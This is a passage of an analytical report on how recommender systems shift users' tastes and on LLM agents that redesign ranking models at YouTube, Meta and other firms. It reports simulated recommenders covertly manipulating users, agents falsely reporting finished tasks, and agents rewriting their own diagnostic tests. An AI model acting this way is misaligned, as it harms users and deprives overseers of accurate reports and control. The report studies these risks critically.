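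The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, and it learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whose opinions it could not usefully change. The same phases appeared with partisan users it had not been trained on.

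Everyone involved knew that the recommender's objective was to get clicks. The researchers could see its strategy because they plotted its choices at each step over 10,000 simulated sessions per user. On a real platform, engineers who looked only at the reward function and total clicks would see a simple objective and a good result, but not the strategy.

A crude recommender that chose the first ten posts at random and then kept to the most successful source earned similar rewards to one that tampered with users. Repeated training still led back to tampering. This comparison doesn't show how much a harmless recommender could earn, because the crude one's random phase included some posts from the opposing side and so polarised users by accident.

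Later evidence has weakened the assumption that opposing posts push people away. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) notes that controlled experiments find little sign of this reaction, and that contact with opposing views has sometimes reduced hostility between political camps. If real users don't react as the simulated ones did, showing them opposing posts would waste recommendations and training would not reward it, though a system might still learn some other way to change them.

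### Putting a price on changed tastes

A company that wanted to prevent this would need to predict how a new recommender will change people before launching it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make such predictions using the records platforms already keep of which items users saw and which they chose. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's preferences at each step, and judged the estimates by how well they predicted the user's next choice. Running the network forward with a different recommender then forecasts how users' preferences will change.

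The network needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers used a common one, in which the probability of choosing item x from a list is proportional to

exp(β × u·x)

Here u·x measures how well the item matches preferences u, and β sets how consistently people choose the best match. They tested the method on simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. Simulated users with certain tastes chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

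To put a price on such changes, the researchers scored each chosen item xₜ three times:

total = Σ (uₜ·xₜ + u₀·xₜ + nₜ·xₜ)

The first term is ordinary engagement, which uses the user's tastes at that moment, uₜ. The second uses the tastes the user started with, u₀. The third uses "natural" tastes, nₜ, which the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender that scores well on only the first term has probably changed what people like.

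| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, trained on the total | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained on the total | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted system, from users who came to choose things that would not have appealed to them at the start. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less. Training on the total kept users much closer to their starting and natural tastes, but it reduced reinforcement learning's engagement by 30 per cent. The paper calls this loss slight, but it would not seem slight at YouTube, where successful changes bring gains of a fraction of a per cent. However, a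 figure from a simulation is weak evidence of how large the loss would be on a real platform.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the total for ordinary reinforcement learning was 8.91 rather than 6.33. The estimates thus overstated the worst system's score, but it was still lower than that of the system trained on the total. The researchers also say they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and that real settings may not have this property.

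### What experiments on people can detect

Outside simulations, researchers have mostly tested the steps of this process separately. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one-sided recommendations change what people watch and think. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw four recommendations split evenly between the two sides, and others saw three that agreed with the video and one that did not.

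The slanted lists changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering the share that conservatives chose by 12. Opinions hardly changed, and the only clear effects, on a scale from 0 to 1, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions.

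The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 from sessions that averaged 23 minutes. These sessions were long compared with the median exposure of 101 seconds in similar studies, but short compared with years of use. If each session moved a viewer by 0.001 and the effects added up, 100 sessions would move that viewer by 0.1, but these experiments would not detect the shift from a single session. They could also miss a small group of susceptible people. If one person in 1,000 were highly susceptible, the four experiments would have included about nine such people. Paul, in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, puts the number of regular YouTube users in America at about 247 million, which at the same rate would include 247,000 highly susceptible people.

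The slanted lists also followed a fixed rule and did not learn from viewers' reactions. The experiments are therefore evidence against the popular claim that one-sided recommendations quickly radicalise people in general, but they did not test an optimiser that searches for whatever changes a particular person.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram have changed real users' feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that showing users fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not make their attitudes less polarised. These experiments can detect whether changing a feed changes its current users, but they can't rule out that earlier years of using the feed had already shaped those users in ways that the change did not reverse.

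Longer exposure to chosen material can change people's political preferences. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), people who watched roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months changed their party preferences, generally by more than the best-studied American campaign methods do. The researchers chose the creators, so the study doesn't show that a ranking system would pick videos to change its users' preferences.

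Audits with automated accounts measure only what a platform offers. They can't detect whether recommendations change people's minds, because the accounts have no opinions. Liu and colleagues describe an audit that used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, although recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) cites a co-author of another audit, who said that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

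The closest real case to the simulations comes from a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, learned from their reactions to the promoted ones that they liked such videos, and went on showing them more.

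This confirms that a working recommender can turn a brief change in what people see into a lasting change in their feeds, contrary to the campaign's purpose. It doesn't confirm that the recommender changed anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues think it discovered an existing liking for celebrity videos, and they support this with data on which videos users saw and how they responded. But viewing would also have risen if users had grown to like these videos more, and the platform's logs don't measure taste.

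Longer experiments have the same problem. Netflix keeps a small share of members on an old version of its recommender for a long period. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses this design to confirm that effects last. If members with the new version watch more, Netflix can't tell from that alone whether the system matched their tastes better or changed their tastes.

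### When a changed taste counts as manipulation

Even perfect measurements of how a recommender changes its users would not show which changes are wrong. A good news feed changes what its readers believe, and a good music service gives people new favourites. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed definitions of manipulation by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

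The bedtime campaign shows that whether a recommender counts as manipulative depends heavily on which element of manipulation is used to judge it. A recommender rewarded for viewing has an incentive to keep people up, but so does nearly every commercial feed. In the paper's sense, a system has intent if people can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning towards an objective, whether or not it is conscious. The simulated recommender that polarised its users fits this definition well, because its early choices make sense only as preparation for later ones, while a system that merely shows more of what people have just watched does not. Both would count as covert, as would probably most other feeds, since users seldom know how a feed influences them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

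Judging whether a recommender has harmed someone requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the comparison is with the person's original tastes, all learning counts as harm. The 2022 simulation avoids this by using "natural" tastes, those a person would develop under random recommendations, but random recommendations also influence people. Someone who comes to love jazz through a well-chosen suggestion might never have heard any in a random feed, and the penalty would count the new taste as a deviation. The researchers accept such false alarms for the sake of caution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

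A platform can penalise only its estimate of a shift in a user's preferences. If a user stops clicking on recipes, they may have lost interest in cooking, or the feed may have been showing them bad recipes. The network in the 2022 simulation relies on an assumption about how people choose to distinguish these cases. Engineers can partly test that assumption by checking whether the network predicts new choices, but they can't check the preferences themselves. An optimiser trained against the estimate could also cause any shift that the estimate misses without being penalised.

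Training a recommender to ignore the future removes the need to estimate users' "natural" tastes. However, the short-sighted system in the same simulation still shifted its users' tastes, and Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer tuning loop can bring back the incentive to do so. A platform could instead measure natural tastes directly by giving a small group a random feed for several months, but many of the group would probably leave, and those who stayed would no longer be typical users.

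## YouTube and Meta: agents that redesign ranking models

YouTube ranks the videos on its watch page with a reinforcement learning model, the kind of system that, in simulations, learned to polarise its users. Language-model agents now redesign that model. Wang and colleagues, the Google engineers who built the agents, describe how they write new code, train the resulting models, choose which versions to test on the public and collect the metrics. Meta has built similar agents for its advert ranking, but its engineers approve the work at more stages.

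### What the model learns and what the agents change

Google was using reinforcement learning for recommendations well before it had these agents. Wang and colleagues cite a Google paper from 2018 on REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if good rewards follow it. That paper added a correction for training on logs in which an older version of the system had chosen the items. YouTube's current model instead estimates the value of each possible ranking:

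Q(s, a) = expected total of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Here s is the situation (the user and the candidate videos), a is an order in which to show the videos, and the r terms are the rewards that follow. Suppose one order is expected to earn 5 points immediately and 2 later, while another is expected to earn 3 immediately and 6 later. This model chooses the second order because its total is 9 points rather than 7, whereas a model that counted only the immediate reward would choose the first.

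YouTube can observe users' long-term satisfaction only slowly and in part, so engineers use logged events to define a reward that stands in for it. Training then finds the model that predicts this reward with the least error. Training doesn't test the definition of the reward, so it can't reveal that the reward is badly chosen. It may even produce a model that predicts the wrong thing more accurately.

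The agents handle the outer of the two nested problems, finding a configuration whose trained model raises the north-star metrics. They can change the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training), the architecture (how the network's layers connect) and the reward. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, they can write a new term for the reward. Because the agents select for long-term results, their search could bring back the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues found in outer tuning loops.

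### One proposal, from a log query to a live test

The system has two agents, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They share an Experiment Journal, which lists past configurations with their scores on stored data and any results from live tests. The offline agent works only with stored data. It starts a new run each day, and every five minutes it proposes changes, schedules training or scores the results. The online agent runs once a day and manages the live tests.

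A proposal to reward videos that people share would begin with an engineer giving the offline agent a broad research idea. The agent's prompt describes it as a "brilliant and innovative machine learning scientist" with expertise in one part of the model. YouTube divides the work by part of the model because an agent with the whole codebase in its prompt began to invent things at around 400,000 tokens (word fragments).

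The agent then queries the user logs. In an example from the paper, it finds that people watch shared videos for longer on average than videos nobody shares. This is only a correlation, since people may share videos because they have already enjoyed them, but the agent still changes the reward code based on it. It writes only the difference from the current file, because it tended to leave out necessary settings or make syntax errors when it wrote the whole file. A typical change affects about ten lines of a definition that has about a thousand.

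Next, the agent trains a model with the new reward, checks how well the model's predictions match which videos people went on to watch for a long time, and adds this score to the journal. It can't use training error to judge the result, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, and so would have the lower error even if people liked its recommendations less.

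The online agent ranks the candidates in the journal and picks the best few for live tests. If the sharing reward is among them, the agent trains a fresh version, assigns it some of YouTube's traffic and records the north-star metrics in the journal. The next day it ranks the candidates again, and any that drop out of the top group lose their traffic and computers.

People are needed only for the initial idea and for an engineer's review of the collected metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero hours.

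### What the agents found

YouTube tested the following changes on two surfaces, meaning parts of its service. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Change | YouTube-level metric, % | Surface-level metric, % |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop) | +0.06 [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12 [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06 [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training a further 2 times faster | +0.01 [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09 [0.04, 0.15] |
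| Gated architecture | +0.06 [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14 [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refined gate | −0.02 [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12 [0.05, 0.19] |
| New reward term | +0.05 [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17 [0.13, 0.22] |
| Tuning of four reward parameters | +0.05 [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21 [0.13, 0.29] |
| Second surface: new optimiser (FTRL) | +0.03 [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16 [0.06, 0.26] |
| Second surface: "wide and deep" architecture | +0.08 [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10 [0.98, 1.22] |

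The agents' gains look tiny, but so do human engineers' gains. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73 per cent on the surface-level metric. Wang and colleagues do not say how many manual launches there were. The comparison also leaves out failed attempts by both agents and engineers, so it doesn't show whether an agent's typical idea is as good as an engineer's.

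The refined gate raised the surface metric but had no detectable effect on the YouTube-wide metric. People may have watched more on that surface and less elsewhere. The two metrics may also measure different things, but the paper doesn't define either one.

The agent's clearest practical success was tuning four reward parameters. Engineers had tried for several months to find values that improved both metrics, and the agent found them in two weeks. It had no offline score, so it relied entirely on live tests. To tell whether the agent reasoned better or simply tested more, readers would need to know how many combinations each side tried.

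The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers run between 1 and 10. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. The computing cost per trained model is the same for agents and people, so the total rises with the number of experiments.

### The rewritten reward

YouTube published the reward before and after the agent's change, with the meaningful parts removed:

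before: (factorA + factorB) × exprC

after: factor_new × (factorA + factorB) × exprC

factor_new = max([blank], 1 − max(0, [blank]) / [blank])

The three blanks are a minimum value, the new signal and the scale on which the formula measures it. The names factorA, factorB and exprC are also placeholders. If the signal is missing, the software treats it as zero, which leaves the old reward unchanged.

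Wang and colleagues say the signal indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. But it seems to measure inactivity, because the new factor in the formula shrinks as the signal grows (assuming the scale is positive). Suppose the signal were the number of minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, the scale were 60, and the factor could not fall below 0.2. A video that used to earn 10 points would then earn 5 after half an hour without a touch, and 2 after an hour or more.

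An engineer who can see the full formula could explain this objective to a colleague. The colleague could object that people who play a concert while cooking also stop touching the screen, and that under such a rule YouTube would learn to value their viewing less. Outsiders can't have that argument because the company has hidden the signal, so the obstacle here is secrecy rather than a lack of understanding. Even the engineer would find it harder to explain why this term worked, given that there were about 100 signals and combinations to choose from.

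### Explanations written before the test

The offline agent has to attach to every proposal a short explanation of what the change is and why it might help. It writes this before anyone has trained or tested the new version, so the explanation is a prediction. A gain in the live test supports the change, but it supports the explanation only if rival explanations implied a different result.

The gated architecture shows how easily a gain can have more than one explanation. The old design passed its inputs through two layers of 128 units and then normalised the result, rescaling the numbers to a standard range. The new one has a single shared layer of 128 units that feeds two layers of 32. One of these is the gate, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the outputs of the other. The gain might have come from the gate, which an agent could say lets the model ignore irrelevant information,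 but it might also have come from the narrower output or the lack of normalisation at that point. When the agent later refined the gate, it combined a new gate function with normalisation, so that test didn't separate the causes either.

Engineers could separate the effects of the gate and the narrower output by training a version with the narrower output but no gate. If the gain remained, the explanation would be wrong. Wang and colleagues report experiments of this kind on the agents, but not on the changes the agents made.

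The paper's conclusions about the agents also go further than the data. The researchers gave each version of the offline agent six runs of 70 ideas and compared normalised losses, where lower is better. The full version scored −0.84 (interval −1.70 to −0.01), and the version without the description of the agent as an expert scored −0.52 (−1.43 to 0.38). The paper calls that description critical, although the intervals largely overlap. The evidence that the agent needs its history is much stronger, because without any it scored 1.05 (0.94 to 1.16).

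The online agent's prompt requires only the name of each chosen configuration and the change it contains, so the agent decides which versions to try on real viewers without giving reasons. YouTube could easily add a field for an explanation, but a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice it made in some other way, so the explanations would need checking too.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has a system that does some of this checking. According to *AgentX* (2026), the company's report on the system, an agent that proposes a new architecture must state in advance how the change should work and what should appear in the training logs if it works that way. The software then compares the logs with that prediction.

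In one case, the agent added a gate that multiplied each input x by tanh(Vx), where V is a table of learned numbers. The model's AUC, a measure of how often it scores an item people chose higher than one they did not, rose by 0.0003. But V had started close to zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so the gate was blocking everything and could not learn. The stated explanation was therefore false, and the system did not record the gain. The agent changed the gate to x(1 + tanh(Vx)), which starts by passing x through unchanged. This time the logs matched the prediction and AUC rose by 0.0022.

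This check catches explanations that rely on a mechanism that never ran. A working gate still may not have caused the gain, so Kuaishou has a second test, which adds one module at a time to a standard model. A module counts as effective if it helps in at least 24 of 32 experiments. A useless module would pass about 0.35 per cent of the time, assuming the experiments were independent and it had an even chance of appearing to help in each one.

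### Guardrails inside and outside the prompt

YouTube's 1 per cent limit on the rise of one metric is an instruction in the online agent's prompt. A language model will usually follow such an instruction, but can misread it or give it too little weight. The agent can also only guess whether a new candidate will break the limit, because the candidate has no live results yet.

Besides this instruction, Wang and colleagues describe the engineer's review of the metrics and a constraint on system costs, such as training costs. They don't mention a program that would end a live test once the metric had risen by 1 per cent. YouTube may have one, since they write that a live service needs strict guardrails. If the engineer's review is the only other safeguard, it can prevent a harmful launch but not harm to viewers during the test.

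The Chinese company NetEase leaves such limits to ordinary software. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe the system it uses for the feeds of a gaming community app. For every protected metric k, a change must satisfy

qₖ × (new value − old value) ≥ −εₖ

where qₖ is 1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower ones are, and εₖ is the largest loss that engineers will accept. A program discards any candidate that fails, however high its main score. These checks use stored data, and engineers decide which of the surviving candidates go into live tests. The records are incomplete, though. NetEase can recover details of the guardrail checks for only part of one feed, so an auditor could not confirm that the software had applied the rule throughout.

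Kuaishou's software restricts which settings its agents may change and releases each change gradually. It combines several business goals into one score. If a change moderately damages a protected metric, the software refers it to human reviewers, who can still approve it if its benefits are large enough. The software can make that referral reliably, but the reviewers still have to decide how much harm to accept for a gain in viewing time.

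### Chance winners

A company that runs many tests will adopt some changes that do nothing. At the usual 5 per cent level, a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result, and half of these results look like improvements. A company that ran live tests of 100 useless changes would therefore expect about 2.5 false improvements and have a 92 per cent chance of at least one.

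How much this matters depends on how many of the ideas are good. The table is based on the assumption that a test detects a useful change 80 per cent of the time.

| Useful changes among 100 | Real winners | False winners | False share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 2.25 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.45 | 60% |

Agents may push a company down this table, because they make it easy to test ideas that an engineer would have rejected. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on another such system, argues that agents have low success rates when they choose their own direction freely, and that each attempt needs a noisy trial that uses a lot of resources. Kuaishou reports that 2.7 per cent of its agents' ideas led to a launchable result, compared with 5.1 per cent of its engineers' ideas. The agents still produced more launchable results per worker because each ran about 12 experiments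 at once, while an engineer ran 1.5.

Kuaishou also published enough data for a rough estimate of how many of its agents' successes were due to chance. Over three weeks, the agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and ten gave results good enough to launch. If the other 90 changes and a few of the winners were useless, about two of the ten winners would be due to chance at the 5 per cent significance level. The true figure is probably lower, because Kuaishou also requires a minimum effect and acceptable guardrail results.

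The same calculation is impossible for YouTube because Wang and colleagues do not state how many of the roughly 100 experiments a week are live tests rather than tests that use only stored data. If ten a week were live, six months would produce 260 live tests and up to 6.5 false improvements. Wang and colleagues also don't describe any statistical correction for running many tests, or report whether engineers repeated the winning tests on new users.

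The confidence intervals do let us judge individual results. The surface-level gain from the new reward term is more than seven times its standard error, which chance would almost never produce in a few hundred tests. The evidence for the YouTube-level gain from tuning the four parameters is weaker. A change with no effect would appear to do as well about once in 400 tests, so luck is a more serious possibility, especially since the agent found those values by live testing alone.

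Selecting only significant results also exaggerates real gains. If a change truly adds 0.02 per cent and the standard error is 0.015 per cent, only a measured gain above about 0.03 per cent would count as significant. Any result that passes the test therefore overstates the true gain by about half or more. A company that adds up its published gains will tend to overestimate its progress.

Errors can accumulate if each winning change becomes the starting point for later work. Zhang and colleagues found this risk in NetEase's system and named it the KEEP ratchet, after the command that accepts a change. The system had completed 1,586 evaluations on stored data and accepted about 4 per cent of changes on one feed and 5 per cent on the other. Its software had a function to raise the threshold for acceptance to allow for random variation between runs, but it was switched off, so a single good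 run could change the code on which all later experiments built.

To see how the ratchet works, suppose the current model's true score is 0.700 and a useless change scores 0.7012 by chance. The system accepts the change, and 0.7012 becomes the score to beat. A useful change that raises the true score to 0.701 will then usually score too low to be accepted, while another lucky run can raise the score to beat again. Because the recorded score can only rise, the model can appear to be improving when it isn't.

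NetEase's engineers still choose which candidates go into live tests, and a separate review decides on full launches. Zhang and colleagues therefore think the immediate harm is wasted experiments and a misdirected search, not bad models in the app. Nine of these reviews recorded gains, but the company did not keep complete links between the stored-data results and the live ones, so nobody can tell how often a lucky run led to a launch.

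A simple remedy is to repeat each successful test on new users. Of 2.5 false winners, only about 0.06 would be expected to pass again. If 100 tests produced ten winners, retesting them would add 10 per cent more live tests. It would also slow each launch, though, and speed is much of what companies gain from using agents.

### Meta: approval at every stage

In March 2026 Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works only on the models that rank adverts. The agent draws up a plan of experiments with an engineer and estimates the computing power it will need, and the engineer must approve the approach before anything runs. The agent then tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the computing budget on the best combinations. It shuts down while a model is training and restarts when the job is done, so a plan can run for weeks with only periodic checks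 by engineers. It handles routine failures itself, but pauses or stops runs that reach the agreed budget.

Testing ideas separately first should also help engineers explain a result. If two changes raise a score by 0.2 and 0.3 per cent alone and by 0.9 per cent together, engineers know that most of the remaining 0.4 comes from their interaction or from noise. YouTube's test of the gated architecture included no such breakdown.

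According to Meta, three engineers used the agent to produce launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, or sixteen in all. Meta bases its claim of a fivefold rise in output on this comparison, which counts proposals rather than successful launches.

Meta also claims that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, but doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of predictions that are correct, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time can't double it. Meta may mean that the agent's improvements were twice as large as those from the previous method, in which case a 1 per cent improvement instead of a 0.5 per cent one would count as doubling.

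A later paper by Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, gives a better idea of the likely scale. It describes a system for exploring changes to advert models at Meta. Many of these researchers are also credited on the Ranking Engineer Agent, but they do not name that agent in the paper, so A-MLE may be a successor, a part of it or a parallel project. On one experimental model, A-MLE reduced prediction error by 0.44 per cent when it followed a single idea and by 2.56 per cent when it combined ideas from several sources. These results come from stored data, and the paper reports no live tests.

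Engineers have to approve A-MLE's work after each main stage. They can replace its hypotheses, change the list of experiments, question the statistics and revise the final proposal. This gives them several chances to find a mistake that YouTube's engineers might see only in the final metrics, if at all.

Gao and colleagues list mistakes that make such checks necessary. The agent called functions that did not exist and mistook computer failures for signs that a good idea was failing. It also promoted a candidate after a single run, even though the results varied enough to need a second. The developers added a rule that automatically repeats runs with high variation, which they say materially reduced this error. Some weaker language models falsely reported that they had completed tasks.

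The prompt's tone also affected the results. With stressful, competitive wording, Claude Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any configuration, but GPT-5 searched more cautiously and lost most of its earlier gains. An engineer trying to understand why an advert model has its present design might therefore need to know which language model searched for it and how the prompt was worded.

Human review depends on how much attention reviewers can give each proposal. If a team receives five times as many proposals and has the same hours to read them, each gets a fifth of the time. Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE's proposals passed review much more often than those from the earlier workflow, and that reviewers praised their statistics and clear accounts of negative results. The work may have been better, or the language model may be good at writing proposals that reviewers like. Gao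 and colleagues do not compare how accepted proposals performed after launch.

Of the 268 ideas that failed Kuaishou's review, 64.7 per cent would have changed a setting that another experiment was already using. Only 1.2 per cent, about three ideas, failed because the hypothesis was weak or the change seemed risky or unlikely to have an effect. The company recorded only one reason for each rejection and checked for conflicts first, so some of the conflicting ideas may also have been weak. Still, a high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers closely question whether the ideas make sense.

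### Systems that rewrite their own methods

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's international business, makes "human-free operation" an explicit goal. EvoRec's agents read research papers, change the model and record the result, for up to 50 rounds. Every five rounds, another agent turns recent experience into general rules that guide later proposals. Under one rule, if a certain score has not improved for three rounds, the system should train on wrong answers that are harder to tell from right ones.

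The rules are in plain language, and each lists the experiments it came from. An engineer could therefore trace a change back to a rule and the rule back to its evidence, which the weights of a neural network would not allow. But the evidence can be thin. This rule rests on three experiments, and it led to the largest gain of any round, 2.31 per cent on a measure of how many relevant items the model finds.

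Mu and colleagues tested the final model for seven days on an advertising platform in South-East Asia, with 20 per cent of users in each group. Revenue rose by 1.85 per cent and the click-through rate by 1.02 per cent, both statistically significant. The paper describes only this one live test, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance than if the model had been chosen as the best of many in live tests. A week is too short to show whether people later tire of the adverts.

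In *Self-EvolveRec*, a research project from the Korean university KAIST and the games company Roblox, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) try to give agents better information about why a model fails. Language models simulate users with different habits and generate complaints about the recommendations, for example that a user wants cheap accessories, not expensive electronics. A diagnostic program also runs tests on the model. One test measures how similar the model's internal descriptions of different items are, because the model can't tell items apart if it describes them all alike.

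The agents rewrite the diagnosis program as they rewrite the model. They partly have to, since an old test may not work on a new kind of component, and doing so lets the system turn a complaint about boredom into a measure of variety. But when the same system changes both the model and the test, a better diagnosis may mean only that the test has become easier. Kim and colleagues limit this risk by keeping a standard accuracy score as the main goal. They have also published their code, so other researchers can repeat their work, unlike the work on YouTube's production system.

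### Who sets the goals

The developers argue that agents free people for more important work. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend their time on guardrails, ethical constraints and the long-term direction of the system. Zhang and colleagues say this has already happened at NetEase, where engineers now define objectives, protected metrics and which parts of the code the agents may change. The argument has some merit, because an engineer who no longer has to restart failed training jobs has more time to ask whether long watch times are a good sign of satisfaction. Agents that keep a full record of failed ideas may also leave a better account than a busy team would.

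So far, all the evidence for these benefits comes from the people who built the systems. Their papers measure output and metric gains, but not whether engineers spend the time they save on goals and limits, or whether they understand their ranking systems better. Running experiments by hand taught engineers which metrics were misleading, and they will need that knowledge to set good limits.

The proposed division of labour also requires people to keep control of the goals. NetEase's software enforces this by checking every proposal before training and sending back any that would alter the frozen objective or the evaluation code. YouTube's engineers choose the north-star metrics, but they let an agent rewrite the reward that the ranking model is trained to maximise. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, saying the agent can "redefine the business logic of success".

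## X: measured effects, published code and missing explanations

Nearly everything outsiders know about the agents at YouTube and Meta comes from the people who built them. X, called Twitter until July 2023, has had more independent scrutiny. Researchers have run experiments on its feed without the company's help, and the company has published large parts of its ranking code. The experiments measure the feed's effects on its readers, and the code shows how the software calculates a score, but neither yet explains why the feed has the political effects that the experiments found.

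### Twitter's study of its own feed

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly two million accounts active each day, with a sample of 4 per cent of the other accounts, which had the ranked feed. Twitter staff and one paid consultant wrote the study, which PNAS published in 2022.

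They measured how much ranking increased the audience for a set of tweets:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw one) / (share of control users who saw one) − 1

A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. If 10 per cent of control users and 25 per cent of ranked-feed users saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification would be 150 per cent.

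The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking enlarged the audience of every major party. In every country except Germany, the audience of the largest mainstream party of the right grew significantly more than that of its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals) and Britain (176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour). Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about ranked feeds, and being in government made no consistent difference.

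When the researchers looked at politicians individually, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles the audience of each of four politicians, from 10 of 100 control users to 20 of 100 ranked-feed users. Party A's two politicians reach different people in both groups, so the party's audience rises from 20 to 40. Party B's two also reach different people in the control group, but ten ranked-feed users see both, so the party's audience rises only from 20 to 30. Party A's amplification is therefore 100 per cent and party B's is 50 per cent, although ranking amplified all four politicians equally.

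The results for news were less clear. Huszár and colleagues sorted about 100 million tweets linking to articles by the publisher's political bias, using ratings from two American organisations. With one set of ratings, ranking favoured partisan publishers over centrist ones, and the right slightly over the left. With the other set, the partisan left gained noticeably less than most other groups. The two organisations disagreed mainly about which publications were left-wing, so part of the result depended on their labels.

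The ranked feed also indirectly affected the control group, whose members saw posts that ranked-feed users had shared. The researchers expect that this reduced the measured differences. Twitter also used the comparison between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment itself influenced how the ranked feed changed over the years.

In the blog post announcing the results, Twitter said that why the pattern occurred was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" than what was happening, because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. The company said it still needed a root-cause analysis. Engadget wrote more bluntly in the headline of *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’* that the company didn't know why.

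Twitter had the code, weights, logs and engineers, so secrecy was not the obstacle. Because the company had not yet done the analysis, its statement doesn't prove that nobody could have found the answer. An obvious test would have been to change one part of the system at a time, such as the weight on replies, and see whether the gap between the parties narrowed.

Twitter said amplification would be a problem if it resulted from how the company had built the algorithm rather than how people used it. That distinction is hard to apply to a system that learns from its users. If people reply more to right-wing politicians and the formula rewards replies, the gap depends on both the replies and the weight given to them, and removing either would close it. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might play a part. The viewer's own politics may also matter. Using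 data donated by volunteers, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that ranking amplified far-left accounts by about 22 per cent for far-left users who followed them. The study had only 51 far-left participants, so the estimate could lie anywhere from 5 to 43 per cent. If ranking favours accounts that agree with the viewer, a party's gain depends partly on how many sympathisers it has on the platform.

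### What readers thought of the ranked feed

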